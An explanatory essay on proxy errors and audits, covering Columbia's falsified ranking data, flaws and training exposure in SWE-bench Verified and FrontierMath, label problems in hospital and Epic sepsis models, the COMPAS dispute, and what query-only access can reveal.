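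Columbia University rose in the U.S. News ranking from 18th place in 1988 to joint second in the 2022 edition. Thaddeus (2022), in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, compared the university's figures with other records. He is a professor of mathematics at Columbia, but he worked mainly from public sources.

| Measure | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure | Record he used |
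| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classes with under 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% | Online class directory |
| Classes with 50 or more | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% | Online class directory |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | At most 96% | College bulletin |
| Faculty who are full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% | Columbia's report to the federal government |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8–11 | Enrolment and staff statistics |

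The class sizes took the most work. Columbia removed its class listings after each semester, but the Internet Archive kept copies, and Thaddeus used them to list several thousand classes. The listings didn't show which graduate classes had undergraduates in them, so he calculated the percentages twice, first assuming that none did and then that all did. The true figure should lie between the two results, and Columbia's 82.5% is far outside that range.

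The full-time figures differ because Columbia counted 173 part-time faculty for U.S. News and 1,662 for the government. Columbia also told the government that it spent $3.1 billion on instruction, while its financial statements for the same year listed $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration and $1.2 billion for patient care. Total spending was the same in both, and the government report had no line for patient care. Thaddeus infers that Columbia reported much of its patient care costs as instruction, though he grants that the two documents follow different accounting rules.

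Thaddeus also found a fault in a figure that Columbia had reported correctly. The graduation rate in the ranking left out transfer students, who were over 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates. Of the students who entered in 2012–13, 96% of non-transfers graduated within six years, but only 85% of transfers did. Including transfers would have moved Columbia from 6th to 26th on that measure. The fault was in how the proxy was defined, and Thaddeus could see it because U.S. News had published the definition.

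Provost Mary Boyce announced that Columbia was reviewing its data and would submit nothing to U.S. News that year (*Provost Mary Boyce's Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey*). In September 2022, she admitted that the university had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and degrees (I Love the Upper West Side, *Following Controversy, Columbia Drops to No. 18 on U.S. News List*). U.S. News dropped Columbia to 18th (The Hill, *The scandal facing college ranking lists, explained*). Thaddeus thought the new rank meant no more than the old one. He called it ridiculous to conclude that Columbia was now worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley (quoted in Fortune, *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky-high value of Ivy League*, 2022).

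Thaddeus showed that the discrepancies favoured Columbia, but did not show that anyone intended them. Columbia could see from the published formula which numbers mattered, and wrong numbers got through because nobody audited them. A secret formula would have left most of the incentive to game the ranking in place, because colleges can guess what improves their rank. It would also have kept Thaddeus from knowing how the ranking counted classes and part-time lecturers.

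Publishing the formula did not let outsiders check every figure, however. All but eight of the top 100 universities published a Common Data Set, a standard form that shows some of the counts behind their figures. Columbia did not, so outsiders could not see how it arrived at 82.5%. Even public numbers can go unchecked for years. Columbia had reported 6 students per faculty member every year since 2008, and Thaddeus found that all of the top ten universities appeared to bend the same rule by leaving out graduate students.

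### A public benchmark and a private one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and an AI system's success rate on them serves as a proxy for its ability. The benchmark's owner can publish the tasks and answers or keep them private, and two well-known benchmarks differ in this respect.

SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source software. A solution counts as correct if it passes automatic tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removed faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports two faults that remained.

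The first was in the tests. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include, and 5.1% had other problems. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the review found about 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

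The second fault was that models had been exposed to tasks in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI thought almost impossible, and in one its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The prompting model had access to the answers, so OpenAI used a further model to check that it hadn't revealed them.

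Together, the two faults could inflate scores, because a model that remembers the expected function name can pass a test that a correct solution using a different name would fail. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it. The evidence for exposure is strong, but the evidence for how much it raised scores is weaker, because a model that remembers some answers might have solved those tasks anyway.

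The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a mostly private set of hundreds of original mathematics problems that can take an expert hours or days. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that human review would follow. The corrected version appeared on 12 June. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

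Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, about a year and a half before the review. OpenAI took roughly as long to audit the public benchmark, so the comparison gives no sign that privacy delayed the discovery. But it covers only two cases, and in both the benchmark's own maker did the large audit. The difficulty of FrontierMath's problems may have mattered more than their privacy, because few people could have found a mistake in them even with full access.

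However, keeping FrontierMath's problems private probably delayed some corrections, though nobody can say how many. Outside users of SWE-bench Verified kept finding smaller faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how Epoch excluded 16 tasks that didn't run reliably, how AI companies left out others, and how the benchmark's developers repaired many over time. Nobody could do the same for FrontierMath's private problems without Epoch's help. Before the review, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, and guessed that this share would level off below 70% with repeated attempts. Some of the remaining problems were presumably faulty rather than too hard, and outside mathematicians with access might have pointed this out.

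The errors seem to have affected the models' scores more than their rankings. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which repeats Epoch's announcements, says the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of FrontierMath's private problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of those, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. But a contributor to *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that even without training on them, a developer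 who can run a private test at will can use it to see which changes to a model work, an advantage that developers without access don't have.

### Middle courses

An owner can show a model to a trusted auditor and keep it from the people it scores. This prevents most gaming, but everyone else has to trust the auditor, and applicants still can't see mistakes in their own cases. The auditor may also depend on the owner for money or access. Epoch runs the FrontierMath benchmark independently, but one of the companies whose models it tests paid for it.

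Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by withholding some solutions from OpenAI. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the hardest problems before the revision, OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems and Epoch held back the other 20. If a model did much better on the 28, that would suggest it had been exposed to their solutions. But with so few problems, a model with a true solve rate of 50% on both groups could easily show a gap of almost 30 percentage points by chance, so the comparison would reveal only a very large advantage.

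Delayed publication lets outsiders check past decisions. The tax office could publish the rules it used five years ago, much as old class listings allowed Thaddeus to check Columbia's figures. But the delay means that a person wrongly refused a loan would learn of the error when the information is of little use to them. Delay also protects the current rule only if it differs from the published one, and an owner who has to keep changing the rule may drop features that work.

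Rotating the test items suits benchmarks and exams better than credit scores. A group described by Scientific American tests AI systems on mathematics in rounds and releases more problems between rounds. New problems cost money, and scores are difficult to compare if one round is harder than the last. Writing the tasks privately is expensive too. OpenAI says its own GDPval, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers mark the answers, takes a lot of resources.

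Moving to a newer public benchmark takes fewer resources, but the new one may soon need replacing too. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro to replace SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark as well. Better models may explain most of the rise, but the pass rate alone is not enough to determine how much.

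Epoch's collection of unsolved mathematics problems has no answer key to leak, because nobody knows the solutions. A program checks any solution that a model proposes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* states that Epoch sells access to these programs and promises not to give any company exclusive access. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* adds that Epoch retires each problem once someone solves it. The method works only where a program can recognise a correct answer. Some of the problems probably have no solution, and Epoch gives no percentage scores for individual systems. The collection can therefore show that a system has made a discovery, but it is a poor way to compare two systems that haven't.

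## What an auditor must see to find a proxy error

A proxy error is a difference between the label and the target. The model's formula contains neither, so it is often less useful to an auditor than the label definition or the outcomes. Auditors can choose from several tests, and an owner who withholds one item usually blocks some of them but not others.

### Reading the label definition

The easiest test is to read what the model predicts and consider who could rank high on the target, which is what the model is meant to measure, but low on the label it actually predicts, or the reverse. An auditor needs only a sentence or two of documentation to do this, and can use the result to raise an objection that the model's owner has to answer. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) mentions a British system for detecting benefit fraud whose label was whether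 a claim contained an inaccuracy. Anyone who reads that definition can see that it counts honest mistakes as fraud.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses only published documents to examine four models that predict whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. The researchers objected that the labels in all four models measure the use of care instead of the need for it, so a sick patient who can't get to a hospital has the same label as a healthy one. They could not say how large the resulting error was.

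A definition also leaves out much of what happens in practice. One of the four models is part of the commercial Johns Hopkins ACG system. Its developers used insurance claims, which list only the prescriptions that patients collected, but many hospitals run the model on their own records, which list every prescription a doctor wrote. The researchers had more unanswered questions about this model than about the other three.

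If the owner withholds the label definition, this test is impossible, and the results of the others become harder to interpret.

### Comparing people with equal scores

An auditor can measure the size of an error by comparing two groups at the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with Black and White patients. The auditor needs each person's score and group, and a measure H that is closer to the target than the label is. The comparison gives the average gap in H between the groups at each score.

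A gap can also come from missing inputs, so it does not prove that the label is wrong. Suppose a model predicts health itself, but its inputs omit a disease that is more common in group A. People in group A will then be sicker than other people with the same score, even though the label is perfect. To tell the two problems apart, the auditor repeats the comparison with the label in place of H. If the gap disappears, the model predicts the label equally well for both groups, so the relationship between the label and H must differ by group.

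The test misses any error that H shares with the label, and any group that nobody recorded. An auditor can run it without the formula, but an owner can block it by withholding the scores or the records needed to match them with H.

### Collecting true outcomes for a sample

If no better measure is on file, the auditor can try to measure the target directly for some cases. At the helpline, the auditor would phone customers and ask whether the employee solved their problem. This gives an estimate of the average discrepancy in each group, with a margin of error.

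A small sample is enough to find a large error. The former bank clerks had an average discrepancy of −20, and everybody else had an average of 0. If individual discrepancies have a standard deviation of 15 within each group, a comparison of ten clerks with ten others has a standard error of

15 × √(2/10) = 6.7

so the difference of 20 is about three standard errors and would be hard to miss. A difference of 5 would require 160 people in each group for the same confidence.

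Some outcomes cannot be observed, however. Coston points out that data on reoffending leave out defendants whom a court detained, because they had no chance to reoffend. A model's owner can also block the test by refusing to say whom the model scored, or weaken it by choosing the sample. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the full list of people scored.

### Comparing candidate labels

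An auditor needs the training data to train the same kind of model on several labels and compare whom each version selects. In the health-cost study, switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The comparison shows how much the choice of label matters, but not which label is right. If all the labels share a fault, such as relying on a doctor's diagnosis, the models may agree and still be wrong.

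*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a way to compare labels with much less data. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and tries to reconstruct it. The researchers train the autoencoder on patients of one race in one risk category, using samples of different sizes. They use how its error shrinks as the samples grow to estimate how many such patients it needs to learn the pattern, and report the base-2 logarithm of that number. If a label means the same thing for both races, the autoencoder should need about the same number of high-risk patients from each.

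They tried this on 1,024 patients from the health-cost data, about 3% of the total, balanced by race. When total costs defined high risk, the two races differed by 0.47 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.52), so the autoencoder needed about 39% more patients of one race than of the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the interval was −0.04 to 0.16, which includes zero. Among low-risk patients, the difference was significant with every label, but smallest with chronic conditions.

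The method picked the label that earlier work had favoured, which is encouraging for such a small sample. But it measures whether two groups of patients look equally complicated, and they could differ for reasons other than a faulty label. When Gulamali and colleagues applied it to a national health survey, the racial difference was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five, so they preferred the five-year label. A death within one year is just as real as a later one, so the larger difference probably reflects who dies early more than any error in recording deaths. Gulamali and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't identify the cause of a difference, and that someone who finds a distorted label still needs a better one to replace it.

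### Reading the inputs and their weights

An auditor with inside access can look for inputs that make sense for the label but not for the target, such as colon cancer screening, which the stroke model counted as a risk factor. The auditor again ends up with an objection, but it is more precise than one based on the label definition because it concerns a specific input and its weight.

Weights are easy to misread when inputs are correlated, since one input's weight may include the effect of another. Inspecting the formula also won't reveal bias that comes through inputs that look reasonable. The health-cost algorithm left out race and used diagnoses, medicines and past costs, none of which would look strange in a medical model. The owner can block this inspection by withholding the formula.

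| Test | Label definition | Individual scores | Measure of the target | Training data | Inputs and weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the label definition | Essential | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Comparing people with equal scores | Helps to explain a gap | Essential | Essential, already on file | Not needed | Not needed |
| Collecting true outcomes | Helps to explain an error | Essential | The auditor collects it | Not needed | Not needed |
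| Comparing candidate labels | Essential | Not needed | Helps to choose between labels | Essential | Inputs only |
| Reading inputs and weights | Helps to show which inputs are suspect | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Essential |

### Testing for a forbidden outcome

Often nobody can measure the target, but the auditor can name something the model should not predict. An admissions score should predict success at university, not the applicant's gender. Psychologists call this discriminant validity, a part of construct validity. Coston turns it into a statistical test that requires only the scores, at least one outcome they may acceptably predict, and the outcome they should not predict.

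The null hypothesis is that the score predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the acceptable one. For admissions, that would be

E[loss on gender] ≤ E[loss on grades]

The auditor first uses held-out cases to fit a curve for each outcome that converts the score into a probability of that outcome. This calibration is necessary because a score built to predict grades isn't on the right scale for predicting gender. The auditor then calculates each person's loss on the acceptable and forbidden outcomes and tests whether the loss on the forbidden one tends to be higher. If there are several acceptable outcomes, the auditor ranks each person's losses and compares the forbidden outcome's average rank with what random shuffling would produce.

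Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the model passes. Failing to reject it is inconclusive, because the model may be flawed or the sample may be too small. The test therefore requires evidence that the model passes instead of assuming it does, which seems right for a decision about someone's career.

Coston applied the test to records of American law students. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. With gender as the fourth outcome, the model passed, because gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for 2.4%. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91%, so the test did not establish discriminant validity for race. A second model, trained to make race hard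 to recover from its internal representation, did not pass either.

The result for race is weaker than it looks. In these data, 93% of people are White. A score with no information at all would, after calibration, give everybody a 93% chance of being White, and its average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened) would be

−(0.93 ln 0.93 + 0.07 ln 0.07) = 0.25

The same useless score would give everyone a 50% chance of above-median grades, with a loss of 0.69, so it would appear to predict race better than grades for every White person in the data. Calibration puts each outcome on its own scale, but it doesn't make a lopsided outcome as hard to predict as an even one.

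For the ordinary model, other evidence supports Coston's concern. If we pick one White and one non-White person at random, the White person has the higher score 89% of the time. If we instead pick one person with above-median first-year grades and one with below-median grades, the person with the better grades has the higher score 63% of the time. These percentages don't depend on how common each outcome is. The evidence against the second model is much weaker, because its predictions had a correlation of 0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades. A fairer comparison would measure how much the score reduces each loss compared with an uninformative score.

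Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, with data from Broward County in Florida. The acceptable outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the forbidden ones were being under 25 and being Black. The test did not establish discriminant validity for either. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 that Coston used because there were two hypotheses. The age result has the same weakness as the law school result for race, since far fewer defendants were under 25 than were re-arrested.

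Coston stresses a more basic limit: a score can pass the test by predicting re-arrest well, even if re-arrest is a poor proxy for crime. The test can rule out one wrong answer, but it doesn't check whether the outcome considered acceptable actually is.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The hospitals' real target is sepsis that doctors have not yet noticed, because an alarm about a patient already being treated is of little use.

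Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's academic health system. They measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

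At the study's alarm threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalisations, so in 1,000 hospitalisations the model would flag about 190 patients, including 23 with sepsis, and miss the other 47 sepsis cases.

Part of the disagreement was about the label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study says Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which don't precisely capture what matters to patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study from another hospital that supports this explanation. In that study, Cull and colleagues used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for the same model, at the top of Epic's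 range. But performance also varies by hospital. When researchers later tested this version at four health systems with a single clinical definition, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

The other suspected fault was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics, so the score may rise because of a suspicion they already have. Suppose that a score does nothing but repeat antibiotic orders, and that doctors have ordered antibiotics for 60% of patients who are about to meet the definition of sepsis and for 10% of the others. Its AUC would be

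(0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 0.75

which looks respectable. If the auditor keeps only the scores from before any order, every patient has the same score and the AUC falls to 0.5.

Kamran and colleagues ran this kind of check on the real model in 2024. Dutta and colleagues report that its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than a coin toss, when Kamran's team kept only predictions made before treatment for sepsis began. This is strong evidence that the model's score had been tracking doctors' decisions, at least in the hospital records studied.

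Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, while the second combines many decision trees. The second version's label is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can also train it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions using 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

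| Measure | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC in Epic's own tests | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version's performance also drops much less when it is tested only on scores from before doctors act. When Wong and colleagues (2026) used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In a separate study of 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC before orders for cultures or antibiotics, but a fall from 0.89 to 0.75 before the first lactate test. They conclude that performance did not decline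 significantly before doctors recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the fall before the lactate test. Their measure of precision also rose, so the restriction may have narrowed the comparison to sicker patients, who are harder to tell apart.

The new label is still a proxy. As the researchers applied Sepsis-3, patients count as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics, so the label misses anyone whose sepsis nobody treated. If the model had correctly flagged such a patient, the records would show a false alarm. An alert can also lead a doctor to order antibiotics, which then help the patient meet the definition and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues (2026) found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the hospitals switched versions, which is somewhat reassuring. Doctors in Massachusetts could not see the scores, so the scores could not have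 influenced the label there.

Dutta and colleagues also checked the scores against two other official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, although the patients and the model stayed the same. Both teams acknowledge that automatic definitions are imperfect, and Wong and colleagues (2026) name physician review of the records as the standard for comparison. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen records to confirm that their definitions worked as intended. Even if all 35 were right, that would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 8%.

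The researchers who tested the first version needed the scores and the patients' records, which any hospital using the model has, but not the formula. Even so, what they described as the model's first independent validation came three years after its release. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes their complaint about "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic gives the full details of the second version's development only to its customers. Dutta and colleagues list medicines among the inputs, but an outsider can't check whether those medicines still include antibiotics.

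According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Secrecy and complexity

The first sepsis model was simple enough for a statistician to read in an afternoon. It was opaque because Epic kept the weights secret, and Epic could have fixed that by publishing them. A model like the second would still have been hard to audit after publication because of its complexity.

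A readable formula gives people something specific to challenge. In the artificial arrest example from earlier, with every variable on the same scale, the model's formula is

score = 0.076 × past arrests + 0.370 × neighbourhood

A defence lawyer who sees this can object that the model weights the defendant's neighbourhood almost five times as heavily as their record. The developer would then have to show that people in heavily policed areas commit more offences, not just that police arrest them more often. In that example, people in those areas did not commit more offences, and the best predictor of behaviour gave neighbourhood a small negative weight.

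Suppose the developer removes neighbourhood and adds a hundred other inputs, such as the distance to the nearest bus stop. Each has a correlation of only 0.32 with neighbourhood and is otherwise unrelated to arrests or to the other inputs, but their average has a correlation of 0.96 with neighbourhood. A model trained on arrests gives each input a weight of about 0.01, which a reader would probably ignore. Yet the model's squared error on behaviour is 1.125, nearly as bad as the 1.140 with neighbourhood itself and still worse than giving everyone the same score.

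In this linear model, an auditor who thought to check for neighbourhood could add up the hundred weights. In a neural network or a large set of decision trees, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so there are no fixed weights to add. The auditor could still compare the scores of people who have the same record but live in different neighbourhoods, without knowing the formula. Complexity therefore mainly makes it harder to read the inputs and weights, but secrecy can block every test, including this comparison.

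In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that owners should not use black box models for high-stakes decisions. She criticises explaining a complex model with a second, simpler one that imitates it. If the imitation always matched the original, the owner could use it instead. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a defendant can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Rudin prefers models that people can follow from the start, and disputes that they must be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful records. Coston cites her paper among work showing that models using only age and prior offences predict reoffending about as well as more complex ones.

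The main reply is that complex models are sometimes more accurate, and a patient may prefer a correct diagnosis to an understandable one. This is most persuasive for tasks such as reading X-rays, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. The more complex version of Epic's sepsis model did better at all four health systems, but Epic changed the label and allowed local training at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from complexity.

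Simple models can also leave out things that matter. One of the hospital models in *A bias evaluation checklist* uses only four inputs, and another uses seven. The researchers worry about this because, in one study of heart attack patients, racial differences in readmission disappeared after adjustment for a comprehensive set of patient characteristics.

When the label is a proxy, both sides of the argument about accuracy usually take too little care. In the arrest example, adding neighbourhood made the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting behaviour. A complex model that finds more such patterns will score higher on the usual accuracy test because it reproduces more of the label's errors. Rudin's opponents therefore need to show that complex models are better at predicting the target, or something closer to it than the label. Her own side has the same problem, since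 the finding that simple models match complex ones at predicting reoffending also relies on arrest records.

### Code without the model

Publishing part of a system may still leave auditors unable to run the important tests. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the social network X published code for the algorithm that chooses posts for its "for you" feed. The release left out the trained model, the data X used to train it, and the weights X gives to different kinds of interaction. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, told Engadget that researchers have the code but can't run the algorithm without the model.

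The release allows the first test because it reveals roughly what the system predicts. A neural network estimates how likely a user is to like or share a post, and these estimates determine the post's rank. An auditor can object that people share things that make them angry as well as things they value, but can't find out how much this affects the feed.

X had disclosed more about the interaction weights in 2023, when a reply was worth 27 retweets. Under that weighting, a post expected to get 10 retweets and one reply scores 37 and ranks above a post expected to get 30 retweets. If a reply were worth 10 retweets, the first post would score 20 and rank below the second. The weights are in effect X's definition of a good post, and X says it withheld them "for security reasons".

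The new version is also more complex. The 2023 version calculated a post's score from counts of likes, shares and replies, which anyone could check by hand, while the new one relies on a network's predictions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that this means X's own engineers can understand fewer of the decisions. Publishing the interaction weights would not solve that problem, but it would let outsiders see how much X values an argument in the replies.

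## What can be learned from a model's answers alone

An auditor with query-only access can run a model but sees only its answers, whereas X's release let researchers read code that they couldn't run. Query-only access is enough to answer some important questions, such as whether a lender's model approves men more often than women.

### Measuring a gap between groups

Suppose an auditor submits n loan applications from men and n from women, and subtracts one approval rate from the other. If both rates are near 50%, the standard error of this gap is

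√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the auditor needs

n = 0.5 × (1.96/0.05)² = 768

or about 770 queries per group. Halving the margin takes four times as many. If the approval rates are near 10%, about 280 queries per group are enough, because the answers vary less.

The calculation is the same for a ten-line scorecard and a huge neural network, but the applications have to resemble real ones. If the men in the auditor's invented applications earn more than the lender's real male applicants, the gap the auditor measures will differ from the gap among real applicants, even if the estimate is precise.

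The auditor can test whether the model uses sex directly by submitting each application twice and changing only that field. If the change alters 10% of the decisions, always in the same direction, about 140 pairs give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. A model can pass this test and still produce a large gap in outcomes between real groups. The health-cost algorithm would have passed it for race because race was not one of its inputs.

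Queries can also reveal a simple formula. If a score is a weighted sum of ten inputs, the auditor can submit one case, then ten more that each raise a different input by one, and read the weights from the changes in the score. (The method takes more queries if scores are rounded, and it fails if the effect of one input depends on the others.) So an owner who lets outsiders query a simple scorecard can't keep its formula secret for long.

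### Two hospitals, one set of answers

A model's answers don't show what its developer trained it to predict, or whether its scores match the target. Suppose two hospitals each use a model to choose patients for extra care, and both models take as inputs a patient's number of illnesses and home district.

At the first hospital, the developer trained the model on spending, in thousands of dollars. Patients in the north cost $3,000 per illness and patients in the south cost $2,000, because southern patients live further from a doctor and go less often. An illness creates the same need for care in both districts.

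At the second hospital, the developer trained the model on need. Nurses visited a sample of patients and rated how much care each one needed. Their ratings averaged 3 points per illness in the north and 2 in the south, because the northern patients are older and each illness affects them more.

Both models therefore give 3 points per illness in the north and 2 in the south.

| Patient | Score from either model | True need at the first hospital | True need at the second hospital |
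| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North, 4 illnesses | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| South, 6 illnesses | 12 | 18 | 12 |

The first hospital treats these two patients as equals although the southern one needs 50% more care. The second hospital is right to treat them as equals. An auditor could submit every possible patient to both models and would get identical answers. In the notation used earlier, the average error for patients with inputs X is

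s(X) − E[Y | X]

and queries give the auditor only s(X).

The auditor would at least discover that living in the south lowers the score, and could ask the hospital why. But to check the hospital's explanation, the auditor would need the label definition or the outcomes used in the previous section's tests. The weights wouldn't help either, since they are 3 and 2 at both hospitals.

### The COMPAS dispute

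Outsiders sometimes have a record of a model's past answers and of what happened afterwards, but can't submit cases of their own. Outsiders were in this position in the dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, gave the news organisation ProPublica the basics of the formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept only those scored before trial and matched them with court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table uses their counts for 6,150 Black and White defendants.

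| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Share with a low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, now called equivant, rejected this. Its *Response to ProPublica* claims to demonstrate "predictive parity", meaning that a given rating is equally reliable for both groups. The last row roughly supports the company. The small difference in that row runs against ProPublica's conclusion, because Black defendants with a medium or high score were slightly more likely than white defendants with such a score to have a new arrest.

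Both sides can be right because the rows are connected. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, v the share with a new arrest among those with a medium or high score, and c the share with a medium or high score among those with a new arrest. Then the false positive rate, which is the second row of the table, is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

If v and c had been the same for both groups, at the overall figures of 61% and 63%, the false positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants, because p differs. That 16-point difference is about three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica found. Publishing the formula would not have settled this part of the argument, because both sides could see the counts and disagreed about which kind of error mattered.

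The gap in p may exaggerate the difference in offending, because arrests also depend on policing. Both sides tested the score against arrests, so neither could check whether it does.

Northpointe also objected that one of ProPublica's analyses included people without a full two years of records. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the statistical method allows for different periods of observation. Barenstein (2019) later reported an important problem in the datasets ProPublica had built to study reoffending within two years, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. Barenstein could look for it because ProPublica had published its data.

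### Trying to rebuild the formula

ProPublica also used a regression to compare defendants with similar ages, criminal records and later arrests, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. This could mean that COMPAS penalises something closely related to race, or that the regression left out something that COMPAS uses. The formula would have helped to tell which explanation was right.

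Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of Northpointe's COMPAS model. According to Northpointe's documentation, the score adds up the defendant's age, the age at first arrest and several subscales, each multiplied by a weight. The subscales summarise a questionnaire and the criminal record. Rudin and colleagues had all four items behind the subscale for criminal involvement, but none of the 12 about work and education and none of the 10 about substance abuse.

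The researchers couldn't fit the whole formula, so they looked only at the lowest score at each age. Someone with a first arrest at their current age and the lowest possible value on every subscale should have the lowest score for that age. If the formula treats age as the documentation describes, these lowest scores should fall along a straight line. Instead, they fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

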